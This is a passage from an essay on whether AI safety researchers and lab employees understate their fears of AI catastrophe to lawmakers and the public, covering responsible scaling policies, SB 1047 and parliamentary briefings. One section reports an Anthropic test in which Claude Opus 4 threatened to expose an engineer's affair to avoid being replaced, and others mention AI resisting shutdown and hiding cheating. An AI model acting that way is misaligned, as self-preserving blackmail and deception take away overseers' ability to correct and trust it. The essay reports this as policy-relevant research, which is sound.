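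Leahy and Alfour called all of this lying. One commenter on their post objected that most people would call the behaviour misleading, and that the word "lying" forced the other side to defend itself against a loaded term. Neyman thought an accusation of bad faith needed strong evidence, because people cannot reason together once one of them treats the other's words as a calculated move. Some researchers use a similarly broad definition of dishonesty, rather than lying. Chicago Booth reports that Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include misleading people on purpose and dodging questions. Leahy and Alfour's first premise is much more plausible with "dishonest" in place of "lying".

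Even so, an omission isn't always dishonest just because a listener might draw a false conclusion from it. Daniel Filan, another commenter, appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what listeners infer from what speakers leave unsaid. Filan gave the example of his taking iron supplements once a week. People who chat with him briefly will assume he doesn't take any, but he hasn't deceived them, because nobody expects to hear about it. He thought it might be just as innocent not to announce a wish for AI progress to stop, and wondered whether only influential people had a duty to disclose it.

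Silence about a risk misleads people who have reason to expect a warning. A junior engineer who never posts about extinction is only withholding her views, because few people look to her for warnings. But if the head of a lab's safety team gives a long talk on the risks of AI and leaves out the one that worries him most, his audience will reasonably infer that it doesn't worry him much.

Eli Tyre had talked to people in AI policy jobs while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them stressed biological weapons while worrying more about an AI takeover. He didn't consider this a lie, but he would call it one if somebody asked them directly about a takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they believed.

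habryka offered a real example. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about catastrophic predictions for human-like AI. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, said that he didn't know and that it was a difficult question, and then recommended safety tests and better tracking of computing power. habryka thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy read the question as being about timing, in which case Matheny was expressing ordinary uncertainty. Ben Pace then watched the recording and noted that the other two witnesses had addressed apocalyptic risk and more or less dismissed it. He concluded that Matheny had avoided answering, which he called "hiding" and not "lying", and Conmy mostly came round to this reading. But they were all guessing at Matheny's private view, so they could not establish that he had hidden anything.

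Few of the ways lab staff hold back are lies in the traditional sense. If an employee thinks a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely but tells a journalist there is "some chance" of one, her statement is true but misleading, because the journalist will assume she would have used a stronger word if she had meant one. She can mislead in a similar way by using deliberately obscure jargon, or by talking at length about terrorists to a listener who wants to know what worries her most. She would be lying if she gave a number lower than her own estimate or denied a fear she has. Leahy and Alfour's charge therefore has force against understatement, but much less against an employee who keeps her opinions to herself and answers honestly when asked.

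### Second-best policies and personal gain

A commenter told Leahy and Alfour that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, but that this becomes dishonest if the campaigner misrepresents their preference elsewhere. By this standard, Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger could support RSPs honestly, since all three had published their more ambitious preferences by the end of October.

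A campaigner for a $15 minimum wage can also mislead by implying that $15 is enough to live on. Christiano saw a similar problem with the name "responsible scaling", which he worried might create a false sense of security. He believed that even a tenfold cut in risk would leave a lot of it, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not being responsible. He was open to changing the name.

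Hubinger objected to the demand that everyone publicly endorse a stop. He thought people should be clear about the risk, but he did not think pressing governments for a generic pause would make good policy. He compared this to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. Collman replied, in effect, that a person can say what would work best without campaigning for it.

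The claim about personal gain is the weakest of the four premises. Collman pointed out that someone who seeks influence to prevent a catastrophe isn't seeking it for themselves in the usual sense, even if they enjoy having it. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the influence is still personal because it serves that person's own idea of what is good. Neither could know anyone's motives. A more useful suggestion came from simeon_c, who thought people should demand unusually high confidence before breaking a moral rule when breaking it also benefits them. This applies especially to lab employees, whose discretion may protect their salary and shares as well as their influence.

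### Whether those who wanted a stop were a minority

Leahy and Alfour wrote that people had told them many times that theirs was "a minority voice", and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping AI progress right away. They blamed colleagues who agreed with them in private but publicly praised RSPs. If they were right, the silence would sustain itself, because each person who kept quiet would make the view seem more fringe and so give others a reason to keep quiet too.

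Nobody in the dispute had a survey to settle this. Seth Herd wrote that most of the serious safety people he heard from believed "We should shut it all down", but also thought that nobody could and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. simeon_c had talked to many people in AI policy and found understatement very common. He recalled that just before the open letter calling for a pause, one of the most senior people in the field said that writing it was stupid and would make later policy work much harder.

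Greenblatt thought that many of the accused didn't hold the belief Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. In his view, a pause on large training runs might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving and developers could advance quickly once it ended. He guessed that RSPs could bring the risk below 5 percent if they were well implemented and a regulator required them. Someone who believes that can promote RSPs over a pause without hiding anything.

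Christiano had reasons of his own not to demand an immediate stop. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he put the chance of very powerful AI arriving by 2030 at only 15 percent. In his essay, he wrote that the current risk was low enough that companies could defend continuing if they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to danger.

Both sides could be partly right because they were often answering different questions. Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all agreed that the world would be safer if everyone stopped. They were much less willing to say that campaigners should demand a stop immediately, given how governments and rival companies were likely to behave. An outsider who heard that Leahy and Alfour were in the minority may have rightly concluded that most safety researchers weren't campaigning for a stop, but wrongly concluded that most didn't want one. A politician deciding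 whether to attempt an international agreement would need to know both what researchers were campaigning for and what they wanted.

There is better evidence that people who spoke plainly suffered for it. Tyre found that almost all established policy people worried about newcomers "poisoning the well" by presenting an idea so badly that officials would dismiss it when an expert raised it later. He thought the effect was real, but suspected that the worry also made people reveal less of what they believed. In their dialogue that autumn, habryka and OliviaJ discussed a related pressure. A few people in AI governance had told OliviaJ that they would play down their friendship with OliviaJ if anyone asked, and wanted OliviaJ to do the same, so OliviaJ could not answer an innocent question honestly without seeming to betray a friend.

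Christiano's frankness did not keep him out of government, though. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, even though he had publicly estimated a 50 percent chance of doom. A researcher without his rare technical standing could not count on the same treatment.

Some company leaders had also made it easier to speak plainly. A commenter called 307th argued that campaigners benefited enormously because they could quote the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the danger of AI. All three had signed a public statement that May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Since they were fairly open about the danger, Leahy and Alfour were hurt most by silence about what to do about it.

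### Alfour's follow-up, and the case for a mix of approaches

Some readers told Alfour that lies of omission are not really lies. In a follow-up, he defined lying as communicating in a way that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He counted omission and misdirection as lying, and thought people could lie by accident or through failing to reflect. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where your friend is, and that people may conceal private matters such as their sexuality.

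If lies can be accidental or justified, as these concessions allow, calling an employee a liar doesn't establish that she did wrong. A critic still has to show that she meant to mislead or that her reasons were inadequate. Alfour's argument about habits is stronger. He thought that when a community excuses dishonesty, dishonest people gain an advantage over honest ones, and more people become dishonest. He wanted very high standards of honesty for matters as serious as extinction, and public pressure on anyone who fell short.

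OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had once had "a very similar rant" but became more sympathetic to policy people after moving to Washington. OliviaJ disliked people explicitly downplaying their fears, but was inclined to accept leaving extinction out of a meeting when it would take too long to explain, and to accept requests for silence meant to keep governments from speeding up AI.

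In the dialogue, OliviaJ also imagined several acquaintances recommending a "portfolio approach" to openness, with different people taking different approaches, and immediately asked what the allocation should be. habryka thought it plausible that the field needed some people working quietly with governments and others warning the public, even though the two groups would interfere with each other.

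A mix of approaches makes sense tactically, since a person who is good at drafting bills may be bad on television, but it doesn't excuse misleading anyone. A lawmaker who meets nine cautious advisers and one blunt campaigner will probably conclude that the campaigner is an outlier. If five of the advisers privately share the campaigner's fears, the lawmaker has misjudged expert opinion and has no way to know that those five were hiding their worry. Dividing the work this way is honest only if such advisers will confirm, when the lawmaker asks, that they are just as worried as the campaigner.

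Conjecture had played the inside game too. habryka said that Alfour had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they made diplomacy with the company harder. The episode suggests that Alfour had been drawn to the reasoning he condemned, though it doesn't refute his argument. It also partly led to a later public dialogue between him and habryka.

### What became of Anthropic's policy

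According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its RSP within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic originally wrote, in a passage PC Gamer quotes, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. In a statement that Firstpost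 reported, it also cited "heightened competition".

Hubinger's plan relied on governments turning voluntary policies into law. Early in 2025, a commenter looking back at his post noted that Anthropic still had not written the requirements for ASL-4, its fourth safety level, and doubted that durable regulation would come in time. Hubinger pointed out that his post had made government action the second step. After version 3.0 appeared, he said this step had become extremely unlikely. The plan's failure doesn't show that he was insincere in 2023, or that a campaign for an immediate stop would have done better.

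The new version raised a fresh question about honesty. habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and worked on the revision, replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. He also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

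If habryka's account is right, those employees gave him a false belief about how firmly the company had committed itself. They may well have believed it too, in which case they were mistaken but not dishonest. But anyone who expected Anthropic to rewrite the policy once it became too burdensome, and who let outsiders keep relying on it, was misleading them by staying silent.

Version 3.0 also came close to what the commenter under Christiano's essay had asked for, by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a section of recommendations for the industry. Readers can now see that the company's own plans fall short of what it considers adequate, which was harder to see when one set of rules covered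 both.

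## What lawmakers are told: California's SB 1047 and private briefings

An adviser who wants a legislator to act on AI may get half an hour and no second meeting. According to the credibility argument, she should start with a danger that already sounds plausible, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, because a legislator who finds the idea of human extinction absurd will stop listening. Once she has proved useful, she can explain that AI might also escape human control.

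Raising bioweapons first with lawmakers has little downside if the same law would also help prevent loss of control. To enforce a rule that companies must test their models for bioweapons knowledge, a government needs inspectors, test methods and the power to block a release. It could later use all of these against a model that resists being shut down.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that high expert credibility is among the AI safety field's strongest assets, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. He also conceded that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and everyone else.

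The plan works only if there is time for a second conversation. Soares adds that an adviser who comes back a year later to say that everyone may die will have to explain why she didn't say so before. She may lose the trust she had built just when she tries to use it.

### "Abstract and distant"

The best-known example from a lab is *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei 2023), which Anthropic's chief executive submitted to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three groups. Short-term risks included bias and misinformation. Medium-term risks, two to three years away, were mainly that people would misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Long-term risks, for which he gave no date, included the possibility that a powerful AI would threaten humanity as a whole.

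Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. He wrote that "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard for policymakers to tackle, so it might be best to work on more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". This is a milder version of the credibility argument, and it stresses what governments can handle rather than how the speaker will look.

He told the senators that the larger danger might sound like science fiction but was at least potentially real, and that he had signed the public statement on extinction that spring. He wanted Congress to make companies pass safety tests before releasing any new model, including tests of whether a system could escape control. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome". Still, senators who trusted his labels would have ranked extinction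 last among the risks. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report of the hearing with bioweapons and placed the existential risk "in the long term".

Bensinger quoted the passage in 2026 as an example of how Amodei talks to lawmakers. He thought that even someone with much longer timelines than Amodei's could not justify calling these risks long-term, abstract or distant. He did not mention that the testimony was nearly three years old, and this omission could mislead readers about what Anthropic was telling Congress by 2026.

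The criticism holds up fairly well even for 2023, though. About two weeks after the hearing, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years an AI might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Someone could believe that and still expect AI capable of overpowering humanity to take much longer. But in his testimony Amodei had urged senators to plan for technology that might be radically different in two to three years, and "distant" is an odd word for what would come after that.

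At least one senator at the hearing was already familiar with the more extreme risks. The U.S. Senate record quotes the senator describing "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", including an AI that resists being turned off. That December, Senate leaders held a forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and invited Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, thanked four senators for the opportunity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan also submitted a statement to the forum series, writing that current systems were not an imminent concern but that there was enough evidence to prepare seriously for much more powerful ones. MIRI was included despite its bluntness, although taking part in a forum gives much less influence than helping to write a bill.

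Anthropic later became much more open with Congress about timing. On 25 June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee on competition with China that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Clark (2025) defined powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He told the committee first that the United States could win the race to build it, and second that winning would not be enough without safety.

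Anthropic's requests of Congress changed less than its timelines did. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones. Amodei had asked for something close to this in 2023, when he described extinction as a distant concern. This supports the idea that a milder warning can accompany a strong request. However, Congress did not grant the request between 2023 and June 2026.

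### What SB 1047 would have done

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. The definition also covered crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

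Soares understates SB 1047 when he summarizes it as a requirement for annual safety reports, but he was right that it did not mention extinction. The drafters described the danger in terms of weapons and public safety, and mentioned an AI turning against people only as one item in a legal definition.

Stronger early versions of the bill would have set up a state agency to oversee the most advanced models, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before anything had gone wrong. In August 2024 legislators dropped the agency and the perjury penalty, and limited the attorney general's ability to sue before a disaster. They also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a requirement that developers take "reasonable care" to prevent harm. Anthropic had requested several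 of these changes, and afterwards wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They wrote in a personal capacity, and current staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly contradicted their employers by signing. People who still worked at a lab could clearly disagree with it openly, at least in a large group.

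The letter's signatories named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons as severe risks, but did not mention AI taking control. The reason isn't clear from the letter alone. They may have been matching the language of the bill, or choosing words that more than a hundred people could agree on. Some may also have worried more about a takeover but thought the governor wouldn't want to hear about it.

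Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### Two lessons from one veto

One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, thought the veto showed that Soares had been wrong to advise building the bill around extinction. The drafter believed the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

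Soares drew the opposite lesson, writing that "people can often tell when you're being fishy." In an account that MIRI published, he cited Senator Ted Cruz's remark that regulation would put the United States behind China and J.D. Vance's remark that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took both as signs that politicians saw an ordinary industry asking for rules that suited it. He thought the bill had invited this reading, because people who believed that everyone might die would not ask for annual reports.

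Soares admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already thought, so the veto didn't show which of them was right. They were also judging the bill by different standards. The friend wanted a law, while Soares, replying to comments on his essay, recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation. He warned that this might be hindsight.

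Later events support the friend's view of what could pass. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An expert report Newsom had commissioned and another year of AI progress may also have helped it pass. But Soares can reply that SB 53 is the kind of law he was complaining about, since nobody thinks publishing a safety plan will stop an AI takeover.

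Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety research group outside the labs, doubted Soares's diagnosis. He argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047, and who had probably persuaded Newsom to veto it, would not have liked a stronger one. He also thought the bill as written would have reduced the risk of AI takeover.

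Shlegeris also doubted that the people he knew were timid with officials. He said those who worked on SB 1047 would happily call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints to help mitigate extreme risks from their work. Soares thought this sentence was an example of the problem. He replied that "risks" usually describes unlikely events, whereas someone who sees a car heading for a cliff shouts for it to stop. He used "courage" to mean naming the danger one actually fears, which he thought people could do politely and without claiming certainty.

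In the comments on MIRI's essay, Soares gave examples of what he wanted people to say. In one, someone who works at a lab says that nobody should be racing towards superintelligence and that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he or she is building it anyway, expecting to do it better than the next person. Soares called the action perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement courageous, if the speaker believed it. His examples of cowardice included someone who fears superintelligence but tells an official that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons.

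This standard is less demanding than some readers assumed. Soares's advice applies to people who hold a strong view but express a weaker one. Another commenter, who put the chance of doom at 25 percent, was being candid by hedging. That commenter could not honestly tell officials that the race was ridiculous and should stop, because they thought a movement to stop it might make matters much worse. Soares and Shlegeris mainly disagreed about how many people express a weaker view than they hold.

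### How officials have responded to blunt warnings

The elected official who surprised the guests at Soares's dinner by fearing superintelligence thought the danger could begin in as little as three years. Soares later said that the dinner took place in late 2024 and that the guests he met again had become much blunter, with good results as far as he could tell. He could not share details of most such conversations, and some people told him the officials were probably saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear.

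Soares had firmer numbers for the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals before it came out in 2025. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. He also did well with prominent people he had a remote personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke.

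MIRI's essay reports that few celebrities answered cold emails, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had agreed to do so publicly. The five endorsements show that security professionals can take a very blunt message seriously without thinking less of the messenger. They are weak evidence about legislators, who have voters and donors to consider and who mostly stayed silent.

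The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements and said they were "slightly breaking" the friend's sense of what people could say in Washington. But Soares noted in a footnote that the friend had only seen courage work in 2025 and cautioned that it might not have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thought attitudes in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If he is right, blunt speakers succeeded in 2025 because their audience had become more receptive, and they might have failed two years earlier.

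Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, gives a more detailed account of such meetings, covering the 50 to 70 that Akash held that May and June while working at the Center for AI Safety. Akash had expected people to laugh at extinction as science fiction, but most were curious and grateful for someone who could explain the basics, and some were already worried.

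Only about one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central role in someone else's bill. Akash counted around four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance legislation. He noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he had wasted their time, and one commenter added that many are hired for their skill at pretending to listen.

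These meetings are weak evidence for bluntness because Akash was not especially blunt. He usually listed superintelligence and loss of control among other threats and rarely made them his main point. He said he would emphasise them more if he did it again. He thought some AI policy people in Washington would lose "seriousness points" by being fully direct, but that the culture there discouraged directness far more than that risk justified. In a later comment under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he wrote that interest in hearing about sudden jumps in AI capability had grown.

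ControlAI's campaign in Britain is a better test, because its staff put extinction in the first sentence of the statement they asked lawmakers to sign. Several MPs and parliamentary staff to whom they showed a draft all predicted that nobody would sign it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to lawmakers in person.

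By 5 May, 125 lawmakers had signed. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that about 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met the group went on to sign. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two chambers, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories in the House of Commons made up roughly 7 percent of its members. The assessment compares the campaign favourably with eight others, but its authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

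Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, so briefing all of Parliament would not win over half of it. A lawmaker can also agree with the whole statement and still think extinction very unlikely, because it attributes that warning to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The rest of it praises specialised AI and asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, says success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which is not what most people who fear a race have in mind.

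Still, the predictions that nobody would sign were wrong, and some supporters have since gone further. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI has shown that blunt warnings can win backbenchers' support, even for a ban, but when the government replied it had not yet won over the ministers who decide what the government will support.

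The campaign is newer in the United States. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026, but there is no comparable list of American lawmakers who signed.

### The case for quiet work

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grant-making, argued that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, export controls on advanced chips, and the labs' responsible scaling policies. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

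Muehlhauser considered the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and wanted people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. Based on his own reasoning, he had thought since 2010 that if anyone built it under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power. He was less certain when he took account of what others thought, and he attributed his more cautious wording to this uncertainty rather than to worries about what one can say in polite company.

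Some items on his list have held up better than others. Anthropic has dropped the commitment to pause that was once central to its scaling policy, but Britain's AI Security Institute became influential at the highest level of government. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, attributes this warning to his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI labs. Two days earlier he had asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were.

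The people Burnham listened to had access because of their expertise and positions, so his conversations are good evidence for the inside game. But he came away alarmed, so they don't support understatement. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May, and its campaign may have made him more willing to ask. Muehlhauser's examples are a better argument for patient work than for hiding one's fears, since someone can spend years quietly drafting export controls and still answer frankly when a minister asks what frightens them.

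Frankness carries risks for people at labs that it doesn't carry for a non-profit. In October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his deep fear of what AI was becoming, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's own interests, here by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks, who had influence over federal AI policy, treated Clark's admission of fear as a reason to distrust everything Anthropic proposed.

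But softer language might not have spared the company this criticism. Sacks was also objecting to its support for state AI laws, and Vance had made much the same complaint about regulation in general without hearing anyone from a lab talk about extinction. When a company asks for rules but says little about why it wants them, its critics can supply their own explanation.

### Letting an experiment carry the message

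Lab researchers can also warn officials by showing them what a model did. In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the emails implied that the replacement shared its values, the model threatened in 84 percent of runs to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement.

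A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about AI acting against its makers' wishes (quoted in Willison, 2026). A legislator would find a transcript harder to dismiss than an engineer's estimate of doom. The engineer also doesn't have to sound alarmed, so she keeps her credibility while still raising loss of control, which the usual talk of terrorists and pathogens leaves out.

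Soares agreed that such results help. In his experience, stories about AI cheating and then hiding it did at least as much to persuade officials as advances in AI capabilities. But the researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, and they had chosen it partly for its effect on an audience. If the presenter doesn't explain this at the outset, a critic who learns it later may feel tricked. The test also doesn't show legislators how likely a catastrophe is, or what the people who ran it expect to happen.

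Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the blackmail at the June 2025 congressional hearing where Clark gave his date for powerful AI. Zvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark tried to reassure Dunn by saying that safety testing might reduce such problems. Dunn thanked him and said, "not sure I feel a lot better".

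## The 2025 exchange between researchers on speaking publicly

Lawmakers usually hear that the race to superintelligence should stop from people who don't work for the companies in it. In September 2025, two critics of the labs, Bagiński and Buteau, published *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, which asked lab staff who privately agreed that the race should stop to say so publicly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind answered that he wouldn't, and Nate Soares of MIRI argued with him at length in the comments. Few people who try to influence the labs from inside have explained their approach as fully as Nanda did.

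### What the post asked for

Bagiński and Buteau addressed people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, who thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on AGI. They said such a researcher could stay at her company, and even help it try to win, as long as she told the public that she would rather everyone stopped. They compared this to American policy on nuclear weapons. The United States did not disarm alone and was willing to build more warheads, but Americans also made clear that they wanted something saner.

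The post asked staff with some influence to press their employer to let colleagues speak without official retaliation, and to tell the public if it refused. It asked everyone else in the field to praise people who joined labs and spoke out, and to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet. It counted someone as having spoken out only if her colleagues could tell whether she would prefer a ban to racing.

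Their main argument was about common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. They used the stag hunt from game theory, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who is unsure of the others goes after a rabbit. Similarly, a lab employee who would welcome an international halt, but doubts that others would, settles for small improvements at her own company. Because she doesn't speak up, her colleagues doubt that she would welcome a halt either.

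Bagiński and Buteau also worried that working at a lab could lead an employee to give up her ambitious plans one at a time, until she stayed only because her replacement might be worse. They suggested that anyone considering a job at a lab ask how surprised they would be if, some years later, they regretted joining or had pushed for much less than they intended.

Buteau added a conversation that is a composite of many private ones with friends at labs. The friend says that calling for an international agreement would make him lose face with colleagues and might get him fired. Buteau replies that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than nagging your own to accept burdens its rivals avoid. The friend accepts the logic but says "the vibes are all wrong". Nobody can check a composite like this, but if it is accurate, some of the silence comes from fear of colleagues' reactions,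 which is closer to preference falsification than to strategy.

Some readers disliked the idea of enforcing a norm, and one called it a threat. One of the post's authors replied that someone who takes all the pizza at a conference gets dirty looks but has not been threatened. Another commenter predicted that such a norm would put people under pressure to make extreme statements. That objection is stronger, because a lab employee's call for a ban is informative mainly when she has nothing to gain by making it. A policymaker learns less from the call if she needed to make it to earn her friends' respect.

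### How Nanda thinks staff gain influence

Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he said it was a mistake to think of a large company as one mind with one goal, because busy decision-makers rely on advisers and different groups protect different interests. In his view, many good ideas go unused because nobody has the job of looking for them, so a safety team can get things done that no one else would have objected to or bothered with.

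Much of this work is mundane. Before engineers add a safety technique to Gemini, Google's main AI model, they want to know whether it solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run, and how much shared code it would change. A monitor that catches requests for help with cybercrime is no use if it keeps interrupting ordinary users, and Nanda said academic papers often don't check for this. People inside the company know which tests matter and can write the code themselves.

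He recommended influencing larger decisions by becoming a "neutral, trusted technical advisor" who understands safety and isn't ideological. He wanted DeepMind's safety team to say so when something was scaremongering, because otherwise nobody would listen when something really was alarming. He cited his manager, Rohin Shah, as someone who had made the company safer this way. Shah told Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had shifted from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful changes through a complicated organisation.

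Holden Karnofsky made a similar case after he joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to companies that compete at the frontier. His family's stake in Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about his judgement, but it doesn't make the point wrong. Only a developer can show, for instance, that a safeguard is affordable in a leading commercial model.

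Beth Barnes of the testing group METR was more pessimistic. She thought that many technical people had joined labs hoping to influence management, then spent their time on research and lacked the skills or time for internal politics. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there was some truth in this. He added that most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to steer the company themselves, but do good research and engineering to support a few senior people who do.

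His account limits the case for silence more than he acknowledged. A junior engineer who contributes by writing good code can probably keep doing so even if the press office objects to her speaking publicly. Senior advisers have more to lose because their influence depends on executives trusting their judgement, but their public warnings would also matter most.

### Whether anyone would notice

Nanda's first reason for refusing was that he disagreed. He thought a ban on AGI was not "remotely politically tractable" and that governments would probably implement one badly. If he were going to campaign for a policy, he would choose one with a better chance. He also didn't think the technical problem was so hard that every plan within the current approach to AI would fail. He told readers they were free to be suspicious of his silence, but asked them to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible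 hypothesis" before concluding that the lab had corrupted him.

Soares answered that it didn't matter much to him whether a halt was feasible. If a researcher believes the world would be better off stopping, saying so tells decision-makers how serious she thinks the situation is. He expected them to act more sensibly the better they understood it. He imagined countries frightened enough to sabotage one another's superintelligence projects even without a treaty. That world would also be dangerous, so the example gives more support to the claim that understanding could change behaviour than to the claim that it would improve it.

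This reply answers people who want a halt but think it unrealistic. It doesn't address Nanda's other point, that he was not convinced a halt was the best realistic plan. Soares seems to have recognised this, because he said he doubted that the trade-offs favoured silence for everyone at the labs, even if they did for Nanda.

Nanda's second reason was that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside DeepMind. Soares thought people were already noticing the lack of such statements. Lab staff often say that AI carries great risks. They rarely say "please shut everyone down including me", though one would expect that from someone who is racing only because others are. Soares had heard several elected officials remark on this. They were unsure whether the danger was real, and the behaviour of the people closest to it added to their confusion.

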